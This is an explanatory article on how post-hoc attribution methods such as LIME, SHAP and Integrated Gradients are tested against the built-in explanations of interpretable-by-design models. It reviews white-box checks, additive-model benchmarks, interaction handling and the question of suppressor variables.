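# Interpretable-by-Design Networks as Ground Truth for Testing Attribution Methods

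## What counts as the right answer when an attribution method is tested?

An attribution method scores each part of a machine-learning model's input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) by its contribution to a particular output, such as a class label or a credit score. For images, the scores are usually shown as a heatmap, known as a saliency map. Attribution scores can help to catch a model that relies on the wrong thing. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a data set in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the class that the model had to predict. That flaw is much easier to spot in a list of influential features than in the raw data.

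Most attribution methods are post-hoc, meaning they are applied to a trained model that was not designed to be interpretable. Their output looks like an explanation whether or not it describes what the model did, so researchers distinguish faithfulness (agreement with what the model computed) from plausibility (agreement with what a person expects to see). Testing has often been weak. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes, Pathak and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that each introduced an explanation method and found that a third offered only anecdotal evidence.

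One proposal for measuring faithfulness uses models that are interpretable by design, meaning that their architecture produces an explanation as part of computing the output. A tester can run post-hoc methods on such a model and score them by how closely they match its built-in explanation, which the test treats as correct.

### One formula, several right answers

Take a lender's model with two features:

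score = 10 + 3 × income − 2 × debt

For an applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 5 (in tens of thousands), the score is 10 + 12 − 10 = 12. The obvious attribution gives income +12 and debt −10, with the constant left over. But to predict how a small change in income or debt would affect the score, we need the slopes, +3 and −2. To explain why this applicant scored lower than the average applicant, we need to compare the two. The average applicant has an income of 5, a debt of 2 and a score of 21, so income contributes 3 × (4 − 5) = −3 and debt contributes −2 × (5 − 2) = −6, which add up to the full difference of −9. The average applicant is the baseline here, meaning the input or average that stands for a feature's absence. Attributions satisfy completeness if they sum to the output or to its difference from the baseline output.

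Income has now scored +12, +3 and −3, and none of these scores is a mistake. Post-hoc methods differ partly in which of these quantities they compute. The gradient method computes the slope of the output with respect to each feature. Input×Gradient multiplies each slope by the feature's value, which gives +12 and −10 for the applicant. Integrated Gradients averages each feature's slope along the straight line from a baseline to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the feature's change from the baseline. Its scores satisfy completeness. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of the input with random noise added, which makes saliency maps less speckled but changes nothing on a straight-line formula like the lender's. Grad-CAM works on convolutional image networks. It weights each feature map in a late layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to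 that map, sums the weighted maps and keeps the positive part. The result is a coarse heatmap that has to be stretched to the size of the image.

Other methods need no gradients and only query the model. Occlusion covers one region of the image at a time, for instance with a grey square, and records how far the output falls. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, switches off random subsets of the input's parts, records the model's output for each variant, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to variants closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. SHAP uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. It estimates how much the output changes when a feature joins those already present, averaged over all the orders in which the features could join. With the average applicant as baseline, SHAP would return the −3 and −6.

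### Why the right scores are usually unknown

The lender's formula is easy to attribute because it only adds its terms. Most networks contain interactions between features, which make the right attribution less clear. Suppose a model multiplies two features with values of 2 and 3, for an output of 6. Setting either feature to zero makes the output zero, so occlusion gives each feature 6, and the scores total twice the output. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, with zero as the baseline, give each feature 3. The multiplication doesn't determine how to divide the 6, and a deep network composes very many such steps.

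In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude from cases like this that asking which of two disagreeing methods is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which set of axioms one prefers. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, which found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. The lender's formula suggests a limit to their argument, though. Once a tester has fixed the baseline and the unit, only one pair of numbers is correct for that applicant, and a method meant to compute those numbers is wrong if it returns anything else.

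When testers don't have a reference answer, they often remove the features with the highest scores and measure how far the output drops. Nauta and colleagues note that critics object to this method because an input with features removed may be unlike anything in the training data. Retraining the model on such inputs addresses the objection, but then the test no longer evaluates the original model. These problems make it appealing to test attribution methods where the right answer is already known.

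### Three kinds of ground truth

The phrase "ground truth" has different meanings in this literature. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) distinguish three of them in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*

Annotation checks compare the scores with what people marked as important, such as a box around the object in a photograph. They measure plausibility, and they can fail a faithful explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues built a useful example for another purpose. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On new photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. A faithful heatmap for this classifier highlights the snow, but an annotator would draw the box around the animal. An annotation check would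 therefore score the faithful heatmap lower than one that wrongly highlights the animal.

In a controlled-data check, the tester instead builds a data set, usually synthetic, in which a model that performs well should follow one particular line of reasoning. Nauta and colleagues describe artificial images of flowers whose colour alone separates the classes, so a good explanation ought to point at the coloured area. But the model is still a black box, and Carmichael and Scheirer stress that good performance does not guarantee that it reasons as the designer intended. Nauta and colleagues ask testers to report near-perfect accuracy as evidence that it does, and add that even then the check covers which features discriminate between the classes, not necessarily how the model combines them. DFKI, the German research centre for artificial intelligence, is more generous: it holds that a reference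 tests faithfulness if it follows uniquely from how the data were produced, and plausibility if it comes from human judgement. The requirement of uniqueness brings this position closer to the more cautious one, because controlled data can still allow more than one line of reasoning. If half of the coloured area is enough to tell the flowers apart, a model may use only that half, and a heatmap that shows this will score lower.

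A white-box check compares an explanation with the known workings of a transparent model, so the tester need not guess what a black box has learned. Carmichael and Scheirer regard this as the best available measure of faithfulness. It is also the rarest of the three approaches. A table in the review by Nauta and colleagues lists seven papers under the white-box check, 18 under controlled synthetic data and about 60 under agreement with domain knowledge, which includes human annotation. A method that passes a white-box check may not do equally well on an opaque network. White-box checks also remain open to the objection that using one explanation as the standard for testing others is circular.

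*A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2021) uses "white box" for any model from which software can extract precise contributions, even if no person could understand the whole formula.

### How much the transparent model gives away

Carmichael and Scheirer grade white-box checks by how much of the right answer they use. Checks in the lowest grade use only the set of features that the model relied on, for example those on the path through a decision tree to the predicted leaf. Checks in the next grade use the ranking of those features, perhaps taken from the coefficients of a logistic regression. The third grade uses numerical contributions that rest on a proxy, such as the gradient. The highest grade uses exact contributions, which are the amounts that the features add to the output.

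Ribeiro and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on LIME in 2016. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees to label product reviews as positive or negative from their words, using 2,000 reviews of books and 2,000 of DVDs. Both kinds of classifier used at most ten features for any one review, so the experimenters knew which words had mattered. They then had each explanation method select up to ten words and measured what fraction of the truly used words it recovered. LIME recovered more than 90% on average for both classifiers and both data sets. A greedy procedure that repeatedly removes the most influential word until the prediction flips did much worse on the trees, because changing a single word often has no effect on a tree's prediction.

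Carmichael and Scheirer classify this experiment as a test of ranking, but they scored it by recall of a set, which belongs to the lowest grade. Recall is lenient because an explanation that listed the four words a classifier used plus six irrelevant ones would still get full marks, and a used word would count as recovered even with the wrong sign or a wildly wrong size. The logistic regression also suits LIME, whose explanations are sparse linear models, so the decision tree results are more informative.

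In *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, Guidotti (2020) generated synthetic transparent classifiers, whose reasons are available by design, so that he could compare the content of explanations with those reasons. The common test at the time measured how well a local explainer reproduced the black box's decisions, but he pointed out that an explanation can lead to the right decision for reasons that are not the model's. For tabular data, the reference is the derivative of the classifier's formula with respect to each feature, which puts the test in the proxy grade.

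In the lender's formula, income has a slope of +3 but pulled the applicant 3 points below average, which shows the problem with using derivatives as the right answer. Carmichael and Scheirer object in their 2021 paper that slope and contribution can have opposite signs, so a method that reports contributions correctly would lose marks. Software can also make the reference scores unreliable. *Generating data with available g.t. feature importance explanations*, from the documentation of teex, a Python toolbox that includes a version of Guidotti's generator, works through an example with four features. For the same observation, the fourth feature's reference score is −0.30 in the full set of 100 observations, −1 in a batch of ten, and +1 when the observation stands alone, because the toolbox rescales the scores across all the observations it is explaining together.

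Exact contributions avoid the proxy. Carmichael and Scheirer, whose own experiments belong to this grade, write the model as a sum,

F(x) = C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₘ,

in which each contribution Cⱼ is the value of some function of a subset of the features. The functions can be as crooked as one likes, provided that the model adds up their results. When a subset holds a single feature, that feature's contribution follows at once. When it holds several, the formula gives one contribution for the whole group and, as with the product of 2 and 3, leaves the division within the group open.

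### The test, step by step

Nauta and colleagues could already describe the white-box check as a standard procedure in their review. The version below includes details from later tests.

1. Train a transparent model on real or synthetic data, or write one down as a formula.
2. For each test input, read the contributions off the model. These form the reference.
3. Run the post-hoc methods on the same model and the same inputs as if the model were a black box. LIME, SHAP and occlusion get only its outputs; gradient methods also need its derivatives.
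4. Convert both sets of scores to the same unit and baseline, and measure how well they agree.

The conversion in step 4 is easy to neglect. Carmichael and Scheirer criticize two earlier studies for treating the coefficients of a linear regression as the exact contributions when testing LIME and SHAP. SHAP outputs contributions relative to a baseline, so they should be compared with the coefficient times the feature's value, adjusted for that baseline. LIME outputs coefficients, but for rescaled data.

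Tests commonly use three kinds of score to measure how well two explanations agree. Cosine distance treats each explanation as a vector with one coordinate per feature, and equals one minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles, and 2 if they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths. Rank correlation compares only the order in which two explanations rank the features, and ranges from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Overlap measures, including the recall in LIME's test, compare sets, such as the ten highest-scoring features in each explanation, or the highlighted region of a heatmap and a reference region.

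None of them corrects for a mismatched reference. Suppose the tester's reference for the loan applicant is the comparison with the average, (−3, −6), and Input×Gradient returns (12, −10). The cosine distance is 0.77, a poor score, even though the method computed its own quantity perfectly. If the reference is instead (12, −10), the slopes alone, (3, −2), score a near-perfect 0.006, even though they measure something else.

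Four architectures have supplied references for such tests, and their built-in explanations are exact at different levels. Additive models are the sums described above. A bag-of-local-features network limits each unit's receptive field (the region of the image that can influence it) to a small patch, computes class scores for each patch separately, and averages them. The output of a B-cos network, named after a cosine-based operation in its layers, equals a single weighted sum of the pixels, with weights that change from image to image. A prototype network compares patches of the image with typical parts learned in training, such as a bird's wing, and bases the class on the similarities. Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, consider the reasoning of prototype networks correct by design, but say that the picture showing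 where in the image a prototype was found is not guaranteed to be correct.

| Architecture | What the output is made of | Level at which the decomposition is exact | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model | Sum of functions of single features or small groups | Feature or feature group | Division of a group's contribution among its members |
| Bag-of-local-features network | Average of class scores from small patches | Patch | Which pixels within a patch mattered |
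| B-cos network | Weighted sum over pixels, with weights specific to the image | Sum over pixels (up to any fixed constant) | Whether this division is the right one among the many with the same total |
| Prototype network | Similarities to learned parts, which feed a linear layer or a decision tree | Prototype | Which pixels produced each similarity |

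## How well do LIME, SHAP and similar methods recover an additive model's contributions?

Additive models are the simplest white boxes to test against, because their output is a sum of contributions, F(x) = C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₘ. A term that depends on one feature is called a main effect, and one that depends jointly on several features is called an interaction effect.

The best-known models of this form are generalized additive models (GAMs). A GAM fits a flexible curve to each feature and adds up the curves' values. The curve for age, for example, can make predicted risk rise and then level off. If the model predicts a class, a link function turns the sum into a probability, so the contributions add up on the log-odds scale, not the probability scale. Neural additive models replace each curve with a small neural network that takes only that feature as input.

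*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) defines a generalized additive model (GAM) of order n as a sum of terms that each involve at most n features. Researchers often regard models of order 1, 2 or 3 as interpretable, partly because the single-feature curves can be plotted. If n equals the total number of features, every function is a GAM of order n.

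### Translating between definitions of contribution

At the input (3, 2), the model F = 2x₁ + x₂² adds 6 and 4 to get 10. If x₁ and x₂² both average 1 in the data, the average output is 3.

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). With the average over the data as the baseline, SHAP gives x₁ a score of 6 − 2 = 4 and x₂ a score of 4 − 1 = 3.

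For LIME, the best linear fit at (3, 2) has slopes of 2 and 4. Multiplying each slope by the feature's value gives 6 and 8, which add up to 4 more than the model's output. The fitted model's intercept of −4 cancels this excess. The −4 comes entirely from x₂, because the tangent to x₂² at 2 is 4x₂ − 4, but LIME doesn't assign the intercept to any feature.

| Quantity | x₁ | x₂ | Sum | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
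| The model's own terms | 6 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| SHAP (centred contributions) | 4 | 3 | 7 | 3, the average output |
| Perfect local linear fit, slope × value | 6 | 8 | 14 | −4, the intercept |

Carmichael and Scheirer convert every explanation to the terms of the table's first row before comparing them. For SHAP, they add back the average of each term, which turns (4, 3) into (6, 4). LIME subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation before fitting, so Carmichael and Scheirer divide each coefficient by the standard deviation and multiply by the feature's original value. For example, if x₁ has a standard deviation of 2, LIME's coefficient on the rescaled feature is 4, and 4 ÷ 2 × 3 gives the 6 in the table. The 8 for x₂ stays the same because this conversion doesn't add the intercept back to the feature that produced it.

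Interactions cause a second mismatch. If the model has one term for features 1 and 2 together, but LIME scores each feature separately, neither score can be compared directly with the term. Carmichael and Scheirer's MatchEffects algorithm handles this by building a graph that links each of the model's terms to every explainer score that shares a feature with it. Each connected piece of the graph becomes a group. If the terms and scores in a group cover exactly the same sets of features, the algorithm compares them one by one. Otherwise it compares the sum of the terms' contributions with the sum of the scores.

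With this grouping, an explainer could get a perfect but uninformative score by attributing the whole output to a single effect that involves every feature. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore also report the mean-average intersection over union (MaIoU). For each link in the graph, they divide the number of shared features by the number of features that appear on either side, then average within each group and across groups. The result is 1 if the explainer's effects involve the same sets of features as the model's.

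### SHAP scores far better than the other methods

Carmichael and Scheirer tested five explainers: LIME, Kernel SHAP (the sampling version of SHAP), partial dependence plots (PDP), MAPLE and SHAPR. PDP sets one feature to a fixed value throughout the data and averages the model's outputs. MAPLE fits a local linear model and uses a random forest to decide which training examples count as neighbours. SHAPR is a variant of SHAP that accounts for dependence between features.

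They first generated 2,000 formulas with between 2 and 1,024 features. Up to 95% of the features were dummies that had no effect on the formula's output, and each interaction involved two or three features. They drew each feature independently from a uniform distribution between −1 and 1. All the explainers' results moved further from the reference as the number of features, interactions, or features per interaction increased, but SHAP stayed closest throughout. Of LIME and MAPLE, one did better on cosine distance and the other on Euclidean distance.

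However, these averages cover different sets of formulas. SHAP explained 91% of the formulas, PDP 82%, MAPLE 80%, SHAPR 40% and LIME 39%. Some methods failed because they perturbed an input to a point where the formula is undefined, and others ran out of memory or time. LIME explained only the simpler of the large formulas, which is why, according to Carmichael and Scheirer, it appears to improve as the number of features grows.

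They then trained GAMs and additive neural networks on three tabular data sets: Boston housing prices, COMPAS reoffending data, and FICO home-equity credit data. For images, they used MNIST handwritten digits, shrunk to 12 × 10 pixels, and a convolutional network whose filters each cover two pixels. The table gives the average cosine distance from the reference, so lower is better.

| Data set | Model | PDP | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | SHAPR |
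|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | GAM | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Boston | Network | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| COMPAS | GAM | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 | – |
| COMPAS | Network | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 | – |
| FICO | GAM | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 | – |
| FICO | Network | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 | – |
| MNIST | Convolutional network | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

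(SHAPR has no results for COMPAS and FICO because the implementation could not handle categorical features.)

On the Boston data, the additive network predicted house prices partly from a feature that encodes the proportion of Black residents in a town. MAPLE missed this feature's effect entirely, so an audit for racial bias that relied on MAPLE would have cleared the model. LIME recovered little more than the effect's average size. SHAP followed the true curve with a typical error of 0.129 times the interquartile range of the true contributions, compared with 1.68 for SHAPR, 3.04 for LIME and 3.59 for MAPLE.

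Carmichael and Scheirer also looked at the worst single explanation from each method. On the Boston GAM, the worst explanations from PDP, LIME and SHAPR gave several effects the wrong sign. On MNIST, the worst explanation from every method, including SHAP, had at least a few wrong signs.

A test that doesn't need the reference is to check whether an explainer's scores add up to nearly the model's output. The rank correlation between accuracy on this test and agreement with the reference ranged from 0.2 on the FICO GAM to 1.0 on the COMPAS network. The individual values are fragile because only four methods were compared on those data sets, so swapping two adjacent methods in a ranking lowers a perfect correlation to 0.8. Still, an explainer can do well on this test and disagree with the reference, because two errors of opposite sign cancel in the sum but leave both scores wrong.

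Carmichael and Scheirer answer the question in their title with a "nuanced 'no'". They add that if an explainer does badly on additive models, there is little reason to trust it on ordinary networks, which contain more interactions.

### Exact Shapley values would get a perfect score

SHAP's distances of 0.000 to 0.003 are weaker evidence for the method than they look, because most of this result follows from the definitions. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that Shapley values exactly recover an additive model without interactions, provided that the method handles missing features in the right way. The "interventional" version does so by fixing the known features and drawing the rest from the data without regard to the known ones. Each feature in an additive model then adds the same amount whichever other features are known, namely its own term minus the average of that term. The Shapley value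 averages this amount over all the orders in which features could join, so it equals the centred contribution.

This holds even if the features are correlated, although whether the model's terms are then the right answer is a separate question. The "observational" version, which draws the missing features from cases that resemble the known ones, recovers the model's terms only if the features are independent. SHAPR estimates this version, so part of its error on the Boston data may come from estimating something other than the model's terms. That can't explain its poor results on the synthetic formulas, whose features were independent.

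Bordt and von Luxburg also checked Kernel SHAP, which approximates the interventional version. They trained a GAM on census data about commuting and plotted one feature's Kernel SHAP scores against the model's own curve for that feature. The scores lay almost exactly on the curve, although it was a step function. A local linear fit could not recover this curve, because a step function is flat almost everywhere and its slope does not show the height of the step. Shapley values depend on the feature values of the case being explained, not on how the model behaves close to it.

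The argument extends to models with interactions once MatchEffects has formed its groups. No two groups share a feature, so the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group. Shapley values add across the functions in a sum, so by completeness the scores within a group total that group's contribution minus its average. Adding the average back gives the reference exactly. Exact interventional Shapley values would therefore have a distance of zero on every formula and every row of the table.

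Any error SHAP shows in this test therefore comes from approximation. Kernel SHAP samples subsets of features instead of evaluating all of them, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature, which is consistent with the growth in error with dimension. Carmichael and Scheirer also gave it only 100 background samples, summarised by clustering. The larger distance on MNIST, with its 120 pixels, is also consistent with approximation error. The test is a useful check on the software, but it can't show that the Shapley value is the best definition of a contribution, because the reference and the method share that definition.

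### Some of LIME's error comes from the translation

The conversion is unequal because it uses information about the true contributions for SHAP but not for LIME. Carmichael and Scheirer convert SHAP's scores by adding back the averages of the true contributions, which they take from the model being tested. They convert LIME's scores using only the means and standard deviations of the input data.

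If SHAP had failed completely in the example above and returned zero for both features, the translation would have turned (0, 0) into (2, 1). That has a cosine distance of only 0.008 from the reference of (6, 4), while a perfect LIME fit, at (6, 8), has a distance of 0.057. The effect disappears if the model's terms average zero. Using the model's averages also doesn't guarantee a good score, since SHAPR went through the same translation and still scored between 0.111 and 0.209. The published comparison didn't include a control that sends all-zero scores through the translation, which would have measured the effect on each data set.

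The reference also contains arbitrary constants. The same function can be written as (2x₁ + 5) + (x₂² − 5), which changes the contributions at (3, 2) from (6, 4) to (11, −1). SHAP's translated scores change with them, because the averages come from the rewritten terms. LIME's distance rises from 0.057 to 0.475, although neither the function nor LIME's explanation has changed. In a neural additive model, each small network can add a constant that another cancels, and it is impossible to tell from the predictions which networks added them.

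Centring the reference solves this problem, because 2x₁ − 2 and x₂² − 1 stay the same however the constants are distributed. Some of LIME's error remains after centring. If x₂ averages 0, LIME's slopes give 2 × (3 − 1) = 4 and 4 × (2 − 0) = 8, against a reference of (4, 3), for a distance of 0.106. This remaining error is real, because the slope at one point doesn't measure how much a curved term has contributed. It may also help explain why LIME did so much worse on the GAMs than on the networks, since the GAMs had 25 splines for each main effect, which let the fitted effects curve a lot.

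PDP's score is probably lowered in a similar way. For an additive model, a feature's partial dependence curve has exactly the right shape, but its height includes the average contributions of all the other features. In the example, PDP gives 6 + 1 = 7 for x₁ and 4 + 2 = 6 for x₂. Carmichael and Scheirer describe translations for the other four methods but read PDP's scores directly off its curve. They observe that some of the explained curves have the right shape at the wrong height, and warn that this can put the features in the wrong order. The warning is fair for tools that rank features by these scores, but subtracting each curve's average would fix the problem.

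### Summing within groups hides how a method splits interactions

Adding an interaction to the example gives F = 2x₁ + x₂² + x₁x₂, which equals 16 at (3, 2). Assume that the features are independent and that x₂ averages 0, so the average output is still 3. The interaction shares a feature with each main effect, so MatchEffects puts all the effects into one group and compares the explanation's total with the true total. SHAP gives 6 to x₁ and 7 to x₂, which, added to the average of 3, gives the correct 16. An explanation that gave 100 to x₁ and −87 to x₂ would have the same total and the same perfect score. MaIoU doesn't distinguish the two explanations either. It equals 0.75 for both, because it depends only on which features each effect involves.

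In the MNIST network, each effect is a function of two neighbouring pixels, so the 120 pixels form 60 pairs. All five explainers have a MaIoU of exactly 0.5 on MNIST because a single pixel covers half of a pair. The cosine distances for MNIST therefore measure how well the methods score pairs, and swapping the scores of the two pixels in every pair would not change them. This matters less on Boston and COMPAS, where most explainers have a MaIoU of at least 0.97, so the models consist almost entirely of main effects.

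Bordt and von Luxburg start from a specific way of writing any function as a sum of main effects and interactions. They show that a feature's Shapley value is its own main effect, plus half of every two-way interaction it takes part in, a third of every three-way interaction, and so on. In the example, the main effects in this decomposition are 4 and 5 and the interaction is 4, so SHAP's scores are 4 + 2 = 6 and 5 + 2 = 7. Nobody can therefore tell from a Shapley value whether it reflects a main effect or an interaction. A feature can also score zero while taking part in several interactions, if their positive and negative contributions cancel.

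The interaction in this decomposition is 4, although the term x₁x₂ in the formula equals 6. Both values are legitimate, because x₁x₂ can be rewritten as (x₁ − 1)x₂ + x₂, where the second part is a main effect of x₂. A model with interactions can be written as a sum in many ways. Bordt and von Luxburg show that these decompositions correspond one-to-one with definitions of what it means for a feature to be absent. A tester who chooses a decomposition as the reference therefore also chooses the version of the Shapley value that goes with it.

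Other methods treat interactions differently. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018) compared four ways of summarising a whole model as a sum of single-feature effects: partial dependence, Shapley values, gradients, and training an additive model to imitate the original. The four described the non-additive parts of the model differently. A tester would most like to tell the methods apart on these parts, but comparing group totals can't do that.

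Methods that report interactions explicitly don't have to split them, and MatchEffects could grade such methods, but none of the five explainers was of this kind. These methods can also report interactions that a model doesn't have. In *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019), Gosiewska and Biecek's method iBreakDown detected interactions in some cases where the models were additive by construction. If a method explains the probability instead of the log-odds, the link function alone can create such interactions, so a tester has to rule that out before concluding that the method is at fault.

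Estimating interactions also takes many samples. Bordt and von Luxburg tested a checkerboard function, which alternates between 0 and 1 on adjacent squares and consists of a single interaction among all the features. They estimated each average with between 100 and 1,000,000 samples. With too few samples, spurious lower-order effects appeared. For a checkerboard with three features, these vanished as the number of samples increased. With seven features, the interaction could be detected reliably, but measuring its size accurately would have taken a prohibitive number of samples.

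### Why do the same methods fail on logistic regression?

Other tests leave out interactions and curves. *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?* (Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2023) used 20 regression and 20 classification data sets. For linear and logistic regression, each feature's reference contribution is its coefficient times the feature's value. In logistic regression, these products add up to the log-odds. Gaussian naive Bayes assumes that each feature follows a bell curve within each class, so the reference contribution is the logarithm of the ratio between the heights of the two curves at the observed value.

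They tested LIME and Kernel SHAP with 5,000 samples each. They also tested local permutation importance (LPI), which replaces a feature's value with those of other cases and records the average change in the output. For the classifiers, they applied the methods to the log-odds so that the link function would not affect the results. Their main measure was Spearman's rank correlation between the explanation and the reference.

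On linear regression, LIME averaged 0.885 and SHAP 0.920, and both stayed above 0.7 on every data set. The averages fell to 0.258 for LIME and 0.212 for SHAP on logistic regression, and to 0.137 and 0.228 on naive Bayes. Rahnama and colleagues conclude that the methods pass the check for linear regression but often fail it for the classifiers.

This is odd, because the log-odds of a logistic regression are as linear as the output of a linear regression. But the data sets differ. Six of the 20 classification sets have only numerical features, while the other 14 include categorical features, which the experimenters converted into columns of zeros and ones. Their published results look very different when averaged separately for these two groups.

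| Model | Data sets | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | all 20 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Logistic regression | 6 with numerical features only | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Logistic regression | 14 with categorical features | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Naive Bayes | 6 with numerical features only | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Naive Bayes | 14 with categorical features | −0.06 | 0.11 | −0.13 |

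Rahnama and colleagues also found that accuracy falls as the number of categorical features rises, and they treat this as a weakness of the explanation methods. The fault could instead lie in the reference scores, which don't subtract each feature's average contribution. This makes no difference for the numerical features, which they standardised to average zero, but the average of a column of zeros and ones is the share of cases in that category. Suppose a category has a coefficient of 2 and covers 60% of the cases. For someone outside it, the reference score is 2 × 0 = 0, while SHAP correctly gives 2 × (0 − 0.6) = −1.2 relative to the average. If features are ranked by the size of their scores, this one comes last in the reference ranking and perhaps first in SHAP's. The reference for naive Bayes has the same problem even with numerical features, because its terms don't generally average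 zero.

Centring can't be the whole explanation. On a spam data set with 58 numerical features and no categorical ones, LIME scored 0.856 on logistic regression and SHAP only 0.223. LPI's results also seem inconsistent with its definition. For a linear model, LPI's formula gives the coefficient times the difference between the feature's average and its value, which is SHAP's score with the sign reversed, so the two should rank features by absolute value in the same order. Yet on linear regression LPI averaged 0.68 and SHAP 0.92, and on a data set about earthquakes LPI scored −0.105 and SHAP 0.845. Something in the implementation or the choice of background data must have affected these numbers, so the low scores are weak evidence that LIME and SHAP can't explain a logistic regression.

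The results also depend on the similarity measure. When Rahnama and colleagues switched from rank correlation to cosine similarity, where 1 is perfect, SHAP's average on linear regression fell from 0.920 to 0.075. Adding a constant to every score preserves the ranking but can greatly change the cosine similarity. The scores (−1, 0, 1) and (9, 10, 11) rank three features identically, yet their cosine similarity is only 0.08. Conversely, in a small example from Rahnama and colleagues, an explanation that completely reverses the ranking of three features still has a cosine similarity of 0.81 with the reference. That is a distance of 0.19, about the same as LIME's on the additive networks for Boston and FICO.

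SHAP doesn't always outperform LIME. Rahnama, Galera Alfaro and colleagues, in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*, tested several methods on a neural additive model that ranks search results using 100 features. They explained the documents that the model ranked second and tenth for 20 queries, and measured how far each method's top features overlapped with the model's own. In most cases their own variants of LIME agreed with the model better than Kernel SHAP or standard LIME did, though no method was best throughout. Their reference for each feature is the raw output of that feature's small network, including any constant the network learned. A large constant can push an unimportant feature to the top of the list. Subtracting each network's average output over the background data would remove these constants and show whether SHAP agreed less well because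 of its estimates or because of the reference.

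## Are an additive model's contributions the truth when features are correlated?

Interventional SHAP recovers an additive model's terms even if the features are correlated, but that only shows that SHAP matches the reference. Correlation also raises a doubt about the reference, because it can lead a model to depend heavily on a feature that is unrelated to the target. Stefan Haufe and colleagues in Berlin argue that an explanation shouldn't mark such a feature as important, even if its term in the model is large.

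### A feature that helps only by cancelling noise

Suppose a blood test measures a disease marker s, but an irrelevant disturbance d shifts the reading. The first feature is the reading, x₁ = s + d, and the second is the disturbance alone, x₂ = d. If s and d are independent and both average zero, x₂ by itself is useless for predicting s. Yet the model F = x₁ − x₂ recovers s exactly. For a patient with s = 2 and d = 3, the contributions of x₁ and x₂ are 5 and −3, which add to 2.

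Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because it is independent of the target but improves the prediction when combined with another feature. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a disease that is equally common in both sexes and a marker for it whose normal level differs between them. A model makes better diagnoses if it subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the marker. A clinician who sees that sex influenced the result may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease.

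The weights of a linear model can make this worse. If the second feature recorded only a third of the disturbance, the model would need a weight of −3 on it, three times the size of the weight on the informative feature. Multiplying weights by feature values removes the effect of scale, but the contribution of −3 remains.

### The case for giving the suppressor a score of zero

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) proposes a minimum requirement called the statistical association property. An attribution method has this property if it gives non-zero scores only to features that are statistically associated with the target. By this standard, x₂ must get a score of zero. The requirement is necessary but not sufficient, because it limits which features can get non-zero scores but doesn't determine what those scores should be.

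Their argument rests on what people do with explanations. A scientist looking for new risk factors would waste an experiment on x₂, and a doctor who changed x₂ would not affect the disease. An expert who knows that x₂ is irrelevant might reject a model that is working correctly. Haufe and colleagues therefore argue that linear models and generalized additive models cannot be interpreted without knowing how the data arose. The same weights could mean that a model combines two independent pieces of evidence, or that it uses one feature to remove noise from another.

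For linear models, the group recommends the activation pattern, which is the covariance of each feature with the model's output. Dividing this covariance by the output's variance gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, because d is independent of s.

### Most methods fail the group's benchmark

Wilming and colleagues built a benchmark on this definition. They generated 100 data sets for each of five signal strengths. Each data set has 1,000 images of 8 × 8 pixels in two classes. The class affects two blobs, in the upper left and lower left of the image. A random disturbance affects both the upper left and the upper right, and correlated noise covers the whole image. The upper right therefore contains no information about the class, but a classifier can use it to remove the disturbance from the upper left.

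They trained logistic regressions, which were almost perfectly accurate at the strongest signal, and counted only the pixels with class signal as important. Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen important pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen unimportant one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME and two methods that shuffle a feature's values levelled off at a median of about 0.6. A version of SHAP that accounts for correlations did moderately well, as did layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output's score backwards through a network. The activation pattern and FIRM, which measures how much the expected output varies with a feature, were close to perfect.

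LIME's low score doesn't show that it misdescribed the classifier. The classifier's own weights also highlight the upper right corner, so a white-box check would penalise an explanation that left this corner blank. The activation pattern's success is also less impressive because the method and the reference share a definition, as with SHAP on additive models. In these data, a pixel is important exactly when it covaries with the class, and the activation pattern measures covariance with a prediction of the class. FIRM is equivalent to the activation pattern here, apart from a rescaling of each feature.

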